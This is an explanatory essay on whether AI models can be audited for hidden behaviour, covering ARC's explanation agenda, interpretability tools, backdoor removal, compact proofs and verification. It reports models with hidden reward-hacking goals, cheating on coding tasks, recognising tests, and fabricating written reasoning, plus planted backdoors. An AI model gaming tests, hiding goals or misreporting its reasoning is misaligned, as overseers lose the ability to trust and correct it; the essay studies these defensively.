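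This would address both deceptive alignment and ELK. But *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all. Progress on matching sampling is therefore progress towards estimating *known* kinds of failure, but it does not yet help with a model that can make a failure look like a success.

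### How far the programme has got

ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified finding explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be tractable. Finding explanations is still the weakest part of the plan. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which someone identifies structure and uses it to correct an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

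In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on one candidate, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. The advice is a set of tables that summarise the function the network has learned, and ARC believes it can build them up during training. It had not yet found an efficient general method for calculating the answer from the tables.

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became sceptical of the programme. One difficulty he raises is that a model's success depends partly on facts about the world that no analysis of its weights could show, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. But if explanations may include unexplained facts about the data, a researcher could dismiss any puzzling behaviour as one more such fact.

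One reply is that researchers can start with purely computational systems, where this excuse doesn't apply. Another, from *A Mike's-Eye View*, is that sampling is a safe way to learn about the data, because nature hasn't been optimised to fool anyone, as the model may have been during training. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but ARC has spent little time on the details.

ARC has published a collection of purely computational test cases. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) consists of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The results for three of them show how quickly the problem gets harder:

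| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood; far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood; roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood; no estimate that matches sampling |

In the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers found several units that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one item left out. They used this idea to build by hand a larger network that is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other units in the trained network have dense connections that the researchers could not untangle, and they could not use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

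These are ordinary trained networks, with no adversary and no planted backdoor, and they are hundreds of millions of times smaller than the largest language models. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely, but it is weaker evidence about audits, which may not require an account of every unit. Sampling is also hard to outperform on a task where the network fails one time in twenty, and would be much easier to outperform on a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

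## The case that trained networks are benign

ARC's researchers could not fully explain a network with 432 weights, but Anthropic's researchers have traced some of the steps by which a commercial model reaches its answers. They settled for much less than a complete explanation, and they hoped that training leaves structure that people can find. They are betting that trained networks are benign cases, meaning easy instances of a problem that is hard in general.

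People use this idea to support two different claims. The strong claim is that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, can become reliable at detecting hidden objectives. The weak claim is that it can help auditors without guaranteeing anything. Finding a single real problem by looking inside a model is enough to establish the weak claim, but the strong claim also requires evidence about the problems researchers did not find.

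### Structure from data and training

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give an ambitious version of the argument from structure. They observe that natural data have patterns at several scales. In a long text, the topic and the speaker change slowly, while grammar and word choice change from one word to the next. A network with limited resources can learn only a small fraction of possible functions, and they expect what it learns to have the same layered organisation as the data.

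Gradient descent may help too, because its small steps tend to find patterns that reduce the error a little at a time. If a rule is useless until every part is in place, learning only some of the parts doesn't reduce the error. This may be why Kaneko's models never learned the trigger rule that combined sixteen numbers using secret weights.

Physicists use a set of techniques called renormalisation to describe a system at a chosen scale while tracking how much the finer details still matter. Greenspan and colleagues want to adapt these techniques to neural networks. They aim to guarantee that, once an auditor knows a network's coarse features, changes to the fine details alone cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount.

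A loan model shows how powerful this would be. Suppose its score depends mostly on income and debts, and that 1,000 yes-or-no details on the form can each raise or lower the score by 0.001. With one multiplication, the auditor can work out that the details together move the score by at most 1 point. So if income and debts leave an applicant more than 1 point short of approval, none of the 2^1000 combinations of details can get the loan approved.

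Suppose the network also has a unit that adds 50 points only when 30 particular details all have the right values. If the details are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, this happens about once in a billion applications. The unit therefore adds only about as much variance to the score as two of the harmless details, and a method that ranks features by variance would discard it along with them. The original bound held because each detail contributed to the score separately. To use that bound on the new network, the auditor would first have to rule out units like this one, which is the problem the audit was meant to solve.

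Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could fail because of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which fade as the description gets coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour. They also say that current tools cannot guarantee anything about what they miss, that nobody yet knows the right notion of scale for a neural network, and that guarantees proved for idealised networks may weaken in realistic ones. Their paper is therefore a research proposal and does not yet offer evidence that real networks allow such guarantees.

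The argument from natural data is also weaker for planted backdoors, which would worry an auditor most. A backdoor planted by a supplier does not come from natural data, so there is less reason to expect it to share that data's structure. A model could be orderly almost everywhere, because it learned almost everything from ordinary data, and still contain one disorderly part.

Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a fair reason to expect progress, since researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But the obfuscated circuits in the hardness theorems are also closed, deterministic and built by people. If trained networks are easier to understand than those circuits,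 their structure must be the reason, and the evidence for that has to come from looking inside them.

### Tracing the steps of a production model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for the strong claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He describes a future "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on having it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

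He is confident because the field has moved quickly. Researchers found early on that most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. They then used sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few *features* from a very large collection. Many features correspond to a single recognisable concept, such as hesitation. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model.

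Amodei adds that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case those 30 million would be about 3 per cent at most. They are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a sparse autoencoder learns from the activations in its training data and has little chance to learn a feature that is active only when a rare trigger appears. Greenspan and colleagues list other weaknesses. Two sparse autoencoders can divide the same model into different features, and a feature may predict what the model does without helping to cause it.

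*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how features combine to carry out computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. It uses a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers first train a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for many of the original's neurons. They run it on a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. They then remove the weak connections, which leaves a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they check whether it also holds for the original by changing the same features there.

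In one test, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

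In another case, closer to an audit, the model had to work out a multiple of the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute internally, and the user suggested an answer. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would lead there. An auditor who read only the written working would have been misled about where the answer came from.

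Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They call their examples existence proofs. Each graph includes error terms for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret these terms. The method also takes as given the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another. In the cosine example, the researchers therefore could not explain why the model attended to the user's hint. For a backdoor, the corresponding question would be why the model reacts to its trigger.

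They also studied a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and not to disclose this. One feature represented these biases and was active on all 100 short dialogues that Lindsey and colleagues tried, but on only one when they removed the dialogue format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would start adding an unrequested verse to a poem fell from about 48 to 12 per cent.

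This is good evidence that a hidden goal can leave a readable trace, but weaker evidence that an auditor would find a goal they didn't already know about. The researchers knew the goal in advance, and they had trained their replacement model on the same documents that taught the language model about the biases. Without those documents, an auditor's replacement model might not have contained such a feature.

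### Reading what a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a team at Anthropic looks for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in a middle layer affects the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. The team averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. To read an activation *h*, they calculate *Jh* and apply the model's last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation generally disposes the model to say.

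In one test, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

The team calls the part of an activation that a small number of these word directions can express the *J-space*. It never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the team asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to replace the chosen item with another. Changing the J-space part of the representation put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for changes of the same size to the rest of the representation.

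When the team suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. This suggests a better argument for the strong claim than the hope of understanding the whole network. A deceptively aligned model would have to judge its situation and plan around it. If models can do that kind of thinking only through a small channel that people can read, an auditor could monitor that channel without having to explain most of the network.

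The lens did show signs of trouble in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. In the model that exploited biases in reward models, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of replies to all three kinds of prompt tested, including unrelated questions such as a multiplication. They never appeared in a comparison model. In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" across 40 ordinary coding requests. These words almost never appeared in a comparison model.

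In both cases the team already knew what was wrong and chose which words to count accordingly. The coding model showed no sign of deception on prompts unrelated to code, so an auditor who tried only those would have missed it. The suspicious words also appeared once the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. So these words alone may not distinguish a model that cheats from one that has only read about cheating.

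The lens can identify only concepts that are single items in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers, and it shows little in roughly the first third of the layers. Most important for an audit, the team cannot predict which computations will use the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

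A hidden behaviour might therefore bypass the channel. Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar in the model that exploited reward models. Its habit of recommending chocolate in recipes came mostly from direct connections that did not pass through the features for the biases. A planted backdoor that inserts bad code after a certain phrase may need no more deliberation than that. If so, reading a model's unspoken words would be a better defence against scheming than against such backdoors.

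### What the unread part could contain

Higher coverage alone would not close this gap. Suppose an auditor can explain 99 per cent of a model's activity on ordinary inputs. A backdoor hardly affects that activity, so all of it could be in the remaining 1 per cent, and raising the figure to 99.9 might not reveal it. Finding a suspicious feature is evidence of a problem, but finding none is evidence of safety only if the search would probably have revealed one that existed.

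One way to avoid this problem is to run only the part of the model that people understand. Anything hidden in the discarded part could then do no harm. But the simplified model would have to work nearly as well as the original, and people's understanding of it would have to be correct. The replacement model behind the attribution graphs cannot yet stand in for the original, because it uses the original's attention patterns and needs error terms to match it. A feature with a harmless label could also carry extra information in its exact strength that the label doesn't cover.

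### Useful without a guarantee

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. Nanda (2025) explains why in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about two essays he had just published. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, they tried to improve scores for how well the features reconstructed a model's activations, and he doubts that they learned much. They made more progress once they asked what the features were useful for.

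Sparse autoencoders did well when researchers did not know what was going on in a model and needed hypotheses. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods such as linear probes and steering vectors did better. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to make a concept stronger or weaker. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding is in the situation where sparse autoencoders helped, though a good hypothesis still needs separate confirmation.

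Nanda's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's score for misaligned behaviour fell to zero, apparently because it had recognised that it was in a test. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then no longer seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so they could measure its behaviour again. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test.

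Nanda's team now chooses a long-term goal, such as making future models believe that they are not being tested, and looks for a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a proxy task that can show whether they have found something true and useful. Nanda's reasons are that it is very easy to fool oneself in interpretability research and that even a true finding may be useless. He also thinks the approach has only recently become practical, because older models did not show behaviour such as test awareness clearly enough to study.

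None of this depends on trained networks being benign in the sense the strong claim requires. A steering vector that works on the model being studied is useful even if no method works on every network. Nanda rejects the idea that interpretability alone will solve safety, but gives a modest example of how it could help. If a model put a serious security hole into monitoring code, its developers would need to know whether it was confused or acting on purpose, and evidence from its internals could help them show which it was.

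Until recently, few examples supported even the weak claim. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he could not point to a success story for interpretability in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used its internal mechanisms. He added that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. The Sonnet 4.5 case partly fills this gap, because the ordinary tests had stopped being informative in that case.

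Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that a method can improve a score on a proxy task without teaching anyone how the model works, and that a real discovery about the model may not improve any score. If researchers keep only the projects that beat simple baselines, they may end up with few that produce understanding. For example, some newer methods train a language model to describe another model's activations in prose. Anthropic's team warns that these descriptions can include things that the activations do not contain. Such a method could do well on a proxy task and still give an auditor an invented account of a model's motives.

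This criticism matters most for the strong claim. Subtracting a vector worked on Sonnet 4.5, but the method explains so little that researchers can't use it to predict which later model it will fail on. Still, the sparse autoencoder work shows that researchers who aim for understanding can also choose a poor measure. The reconstruction score was supposed to track understanding, and Nanda's team could not tell whether it did until they tried to use the results.

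### How pessimistic to be

Christiano and his colleagues would reject a method because of one plausible story in which it fails. One can object that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible, so researchers who adopt them learn only that nothing works. Machine learning itself depends on assumptions about the world. The bank's auditor can draw conclusions about untested applications only by assuming something about how they relate to the tested ones. Similarly, no known technique makes a language model resist every input from even a fairly restricted adversary. Assumptions based on experiments with real models may be more productive, and some may continue to hold in far more capable systems.

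The reply is that worst-case guarantees are possible for some goals but not others. No method can predict well in every possible world, but some methods are guaranteed to do almost as well as the best of a given set of strategies, even in the worst case. It might also be possible to guarantee that a model will never deliberately cause harm, even though it is impossible to guarantee that it will always be right. Nobody has shown that a guarantee against deliberate harm is achievable, but the impossibility of other worst-case guarantees doesn't rule it out.

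It is also hard to judge in advance whether an empirical assumption will continue to hold. The assumption that complex reasoning passes through the J-space has some support beyond a single model, since the Anthropic team confirmed its key results for Sonnet 4.5 on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But the same company made all three models and presumably trained them in similar ways.

Another of the team's experiments shows why the training method matters. The team interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. On a set of cases where an agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its J-space. Removing the directions for such words raised the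 score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on them. Developers can therefore change what the lens displays by training a model on what it would say if asked. In this case the model's conduct improved along with the words in its J-space, but an auditor would need to check that this still holds each time a developer adopts a new training method.

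## Changing the task instead of solving the hard one

The bank needs loan decisions it can rely on, which doesn't strictly require knowing whether its model contains a backdoor or how the model works. A hardness theorem rules out an efficient way to answer one precisely stated question, and an easier question may serve the bank just as well. Some researchers therefore use the theorems to decide which questions they should no longer try to answer.

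### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* compares this approach to washing one's hands, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir, one of the researchers behind the 2022 theorems on undetectable backdoors. People can't see germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. The paper that proved those theorems, by Goldwasser and colleagues, already included a way to "immunize" a model while it is in use.

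The method comes from work in the 1980s on correcting the errors of unreliable programs. It applies when the right answer for one input follows from the right answers for other, random inputs. Suppose a function *f* should multiply whole numbers from 0 to 100 by 7, in arithmetic that wraps round so that 101 counts as 0. The supplier has changed a single answer, so that *f*(40) is 0 instead of 78. To get the answer for *x* = 40, the user picks a random number *r* and computes

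*f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

If both answers are right, this equals 7(*x* + *r*) − 7*r*, which is 7*x*. With *r* = 25, the user looks up *f*(65) = 51 and *f*(25) = 74. The difference is −23, which wraps round to 78, so the user gets the right value of *f*(40) without asking for it.

This fails only if one of the two lookups lands on 40, that is, if *r* is 0 or 40. More generally, suppose *f* agrees with a linear function on 99 per cent of inputs. *r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any input, so each has a 1 per cent chance of landing on one where *f* disagrees with the linear function. The chance that at least one does is at most 2 per cent, so the corrected answer is right with a probability of at least 98 per cent for every *x*, including a trigger on which the model alone is always wrong. If the user repeats this eleven times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an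 error falls below one in 30 million.

The supplier can't prepare for this, because the user chooses *r* after receiving the model. The guarantee also covers bad behaviour that nobody planted, since it applies to any function that is right often enough. The user can check how often the model is right by testing it on random examples with known answers. The user's only untested assumption is that the true answers follow a linear rule.

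Randomised smoothing, an existing defence, also combines the model's answers to several random inputs, but it chooses inputs close to the one in question. A supplier can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers to every input near the trigger, which hardly changes the model's overall accuracy.

### From wrap-around arithmetic to real data

Incomes and debts don't wrap round, so if the bank adds a random amount to an applicant's income, the result may fall outside the range the model was built for, or in a region that the supplier has corrupted. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids this by picking two random points on a line through the application. Each point, on its own, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed range. The bank draws a straight line through the model's two answers, extends it to the application, and reads off the corrected score. It repeats this several times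 and takes the median score.

The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, but extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 features, the proof guarantees a score within 1 point only if the original model is within 1/2,000 of a point on most inputs. The supplier can still choose where the score falls within that final margin of error. A refined version removes this systematic bias if any noise in the true data is harmless and the bank has some labelled examples.

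The method also works when the true rule is a polynomial, but the errors then grow exponentially with its degree. Much of this growth is unavoidable. For example, on a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the rule "1 minus the squared distance from the centre" equals 1 at the centre but is less than 0.01 at all but one in 10^21 points, because almost all of the ball's volume is near its surface. A model that always outputs 0 would look almost perfect on random inputs but be completely wrong at the centre, and no number of queries to that model would reveal the right answer there.

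For forms made up of yes-or-no questions, the paper gives a method for building a whole new model. The method works for rules that depend on only a few of the answers and for shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to find which combinations of answers matter, then uses fresh labelled data to estimate how much each one matters. For some of these rules, this is much faster than any known way of learning them from random examples.

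However, the proof requires severe conditions. For a form with 128 questions and a tree that uses at most seven of them, the suspect model must be wrong on fewer than about one in 590,000 forms. The true answers must also fit such a tree about as closely, and loan repayments surely don't.

All these results also assume that every allowed input is equally likely, which is not true of loan applications or text. Some assumption about the inputs is necessary, because removing a backdoor is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources than training a new model, and no black-box method that has to work for every distribution of inputs can use far fewer.

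Language models are even further from these conditions. Someone would have to find a way to split a prompt into random prompts whose answers together determine the right answer to the original. It is hard to see what that could mean for a request to summarise a contract. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* calls its results preliminary and leaves open whether this type of defence would also work for broader kinds of rule that are common in real data.

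### Proving a weaker statement about one network

The theorems on verification apply to methods that must decide correctly for every network. A researcher with a single network can instead try to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, and accept a bound below the true value. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, and ARC used their experiment to explain why it had given up on proofs.

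"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers, each 32 units wide, trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It finds that each network gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. It also proves that such a network must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers. Both facts reduce the number of cases a proof has to cover.

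| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million lists | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 2^21 | 70.2% |

Checking only the simpler lists reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The next step reduces the computation by a factor of only 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Part of this loss comes from treating connected parts of the network separately. If two parts depend on the same number, the quickest bound uses the worst value for each, even when no single value is the worst for both. One correction for this raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

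The guarantees were also tighter for networks that more closely fitted the researchers' simplified description. A wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee but never a false one, because the proof method is valid for every network of this type. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations found by other means. Such a test would be valuable to an auditor whose interpretability tool has produced a plausible explanation of a model.

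The proofs are much less useful for ruling out a hidden behaviour, because they concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and any one of those could be a trigger. To rule out every error, the guarantee would have to exceed 99.999994 per cent.

Better explanations can make the bounds much tighter. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine two operations, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. Its explanation of these networks led to tighter bounds and shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. But these networks, too, perform a task with an exact mathematical rule.

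Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive them from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations in many layers with a single set of features. The paper tests it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories.

The proof works through the model one layer at a time. Each layer can magnify the error in the previous layer's description, and its own description adds more. If every layer doubled the error and added 0.1, the bound on the error would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.7 after three and 102.3 after ten. For the whole story-writing model, the bound is too loose to be informative, although the method gives meaningful bounds within some single layers.

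Much of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron. The researchers retrained the crosscoder to make one feature dominate at each neuron. This raised the largest feature's average share from 30 to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder reproduced the activations almost as well as before. They still consider the method impractical for large models. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, as ARC now tries to do.

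### Building systems that come with a guarantee

If a network is harmless but has no short proof that it is, a developer, unlike an auditor, can discard it and try to build a harmless one that has such a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of this kind. The guarantee relies on three components. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to it. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

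How much the world model has to include depends on the specification. The bank might require the same decision for any two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The supplier can guarantee this without knowing anything about the world, by leaving the name out of the network's inputs. But if the bank wants a guarantee that no more than 2 per cent of its borrowers will default, the supplier needs a model of borrowers, employers and the economy. Even a flawless proof based on that model can be wrong about real borrowers.

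Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should allow for more outcomes than could really happen, as a precaution.

Critics doubt that anyone can specify the properties that matter most. A world model written by people would leave out the unknown physical effect that defeats the SmartVault's camera, so the system could meet its specification and still lose the diamond. The specification would also be hard to write, because it would have to settle borderline cases, such as whether a diamond whose atoms are slowly replaced is still the same diamond.

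Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the setting where the system will work. This is a good answer for a system with a narrow job and few ways to affect the world, but much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its replies. Developers could train a neural network to serve as the world model, but they would then need to know whether that network has hidden faults.

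ARC's objection to proofs concerns the many interactions inside a large network, so even a perfect specification would not answer it. A developer who wants a guarantee may therefore have to use a simpler kind of system, which may do its job less well.

### What an outside auditor can use

Two approaches from earlier sections, judging each input as it arrives and recording a network's structure during training, also change the task. All five approaches depend on conditions that an auditor of a finished model can't create.

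| New task | What it requires | Who controls this |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the answers without inspecting the model | True answers that follow a simple kind of rule, and inputs with a known distribution | Nobody; it depends on the subject matter |
| Prove a lower bound on accuracy | The weights, a good explanation and, so far, a tiny network | The developer, through the choice of network |
| Build a system with a guarantee | A design that allows verification, a world model and a specification | The developer |
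| Judge each input as it arrives | A suitable class of models, such as decision trees | The developer, through the choice of class |
| Record structure during training | Access to the whole training run | The developer |

Correcting the answers requires the least access, because black-box queries and sometimes a few labelled examples are enough. But it can depend on the task following a simple rule, such as a linear one, and an auditor can't make loan repayments do that. Anyone with the weights can attempt a compact proof, but it will succeed only if the network is small and regular enough, which the supplier decided long before the audit.

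The bank has more influence than its auditor if it acts before ordering the model. It can require a decision tree, a record of the training run or a proof delivered with the weights, and weigh any loss of accuracy against the risk it avoids. A company that buys access to an existing language model has to take it as it is. None of these methods has yet produced a useful guarantee for a whole language model, even one with only 33 million parameters.

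## Whether trained networks are hard instances

The theorems about hidden behaviour and explanation use networks built to encode a formula or protect a secret. Computer scientists have often had to ask whether such constructed cases resemble those that arise in practice. People now routinely solve some problems that have hardness results, while others remain hard after decades of effort.

### Problems that proved easier than their theorems

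A linear program is the problem of finding the best choice that satisfies a set of linear inequalities, such as the most profitable mix of loans that keeps a bank within its limits on capital and risk. The permitted choices form a solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is a best choice. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. It has worked well since the 1940s, although mathematicians later constructed programs with *d* variables on which a standard version visits all 2^*d* corners.

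Spielman and Teng explained the gap in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2001). In their framework, an adversary chooses a linear program, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and the analyst calculates the average running time over the noise. They proved that for the simplex method this average is at most polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Even when the simplex method is slow on a particular program, it is fast on almost every program near it.

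Their original bound was far too large to explain the method's actual speed, since halving the noise multiplied the bound by 2^30, or about a billion. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) proved a bound for one version of the method that grows by only about 41 per cent when the noise halves. They also showed that no version can have a much weaker dependence on the noise.

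The simplex method is a weaker precedent for neural networks than it looks. Other methods solve every linear program in polynomial time, so the bad cases for the simplex method were never evidence that the problem itself was hard. Slight noise also has little effect on a network that encodes a formula. Suppose 10,000 units each check a clause, and the output fires if their results add up to at least 9,999.5. If every weight gets random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1. Changing the answer on yes-or-no inputs would take an error of about 0.5, so the noisy network almost certainly still encodes the formula. A method that was fast on all slightly noisy networks would therefore be fast on satisfiability too.

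Satisfiability is a closer precedent because it is NP-complete. Modern solvers nevertheless handle many of the formulas with millions of variables that engineers produce when checking chips and software. A solver guesses values until it reaches a contradiction, works out which guesses caused it, and adds a clause forbidding that combination. If a = 1 and c = 1 can't both hold, the solver never tries them together again. With 50 other variables, that clause rules out 2^50 combinations. The technique suits industrial formulas because engineers design systems in parts, so a contradiction often involves only a few variables.

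Training a neural network is also hard in theory. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) recounts Blum and Rivest's proof that training is NP-complete even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) places the exact problem in a class that theorists believe is harder than NP. It also notes that its proof uses a specially chosen architecture and that people who train networks may not care about the exact optimum.

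Giving up the exact optimum doesn't fully explain why training works. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) describes hardness results in which no efficient algorithm always finds a predictor that does well on new data, even when the data comes from a small two-layer network and the learner may use any kind of predictor. Networks still train successfully on many real tasks, so those tasks must be easier than the ones in the proofs.

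Training is the most encouraging precedent for auditors, because it also involves neural networks. But a developer can measure a network's error on test data, and train a bigger network or collect more data if the error is too high. An auditor who settles for finding most hidden behaviours has no similar way to measure how many remain.

### Problems that stayed hard

If each clause of a 3SAT formula contains three variables picked at random, the formula's difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. With few clauses, a formula has many solutions and solvers quickly find one. With very many, solvers reach contradictions early. At about 4.27 clauses per variable, formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one, and proving that a formula near this threshold has no solution can be infeasible with well under a thousand variables. These formulas are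 hard, though nobody designs them to be, because they have no parts that a solver can deal with separately.

Solvers make no useful progress on finding a cipher's key, even though the search can be written as a formula much smaller than the industrial formulas. Ciphers in use are this hard partly because cryptographers publish their designs, invite others to attack them and abandon the ones that fail.

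Exact verification of neural networks falls in between. A verifier might have to prove that a network gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of a given one. The leading tools first calculate the range of values that each unit could take. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1 and a network outputs ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Each unit can reach 1, so a quick calculation shows only that the output is at most 2. If the tool treats positive and negative *x* separately, one unit is always off and the bound falls to the correct value, 1. Each unit that could be on or off may need such a split, so 50 of them could produce 2^50 cases.

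*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these tools have improved. One set of tests uses small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools each completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Across the main track, the winning tool correctly settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks, with an average time limit of under two and a half minutes.

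The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger. The questions about VGGNet16 concern changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have at most 76,000 parameters. The people who proposed them made them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify.

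Verification difficulty depends on more than network size. In another experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe, a leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of the checks. On one task with small changes to the pictures, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent. With larger changes to the same pictures, and networks trained to resist them, widening made almost no difference (1.34 against 1.32 per cent).

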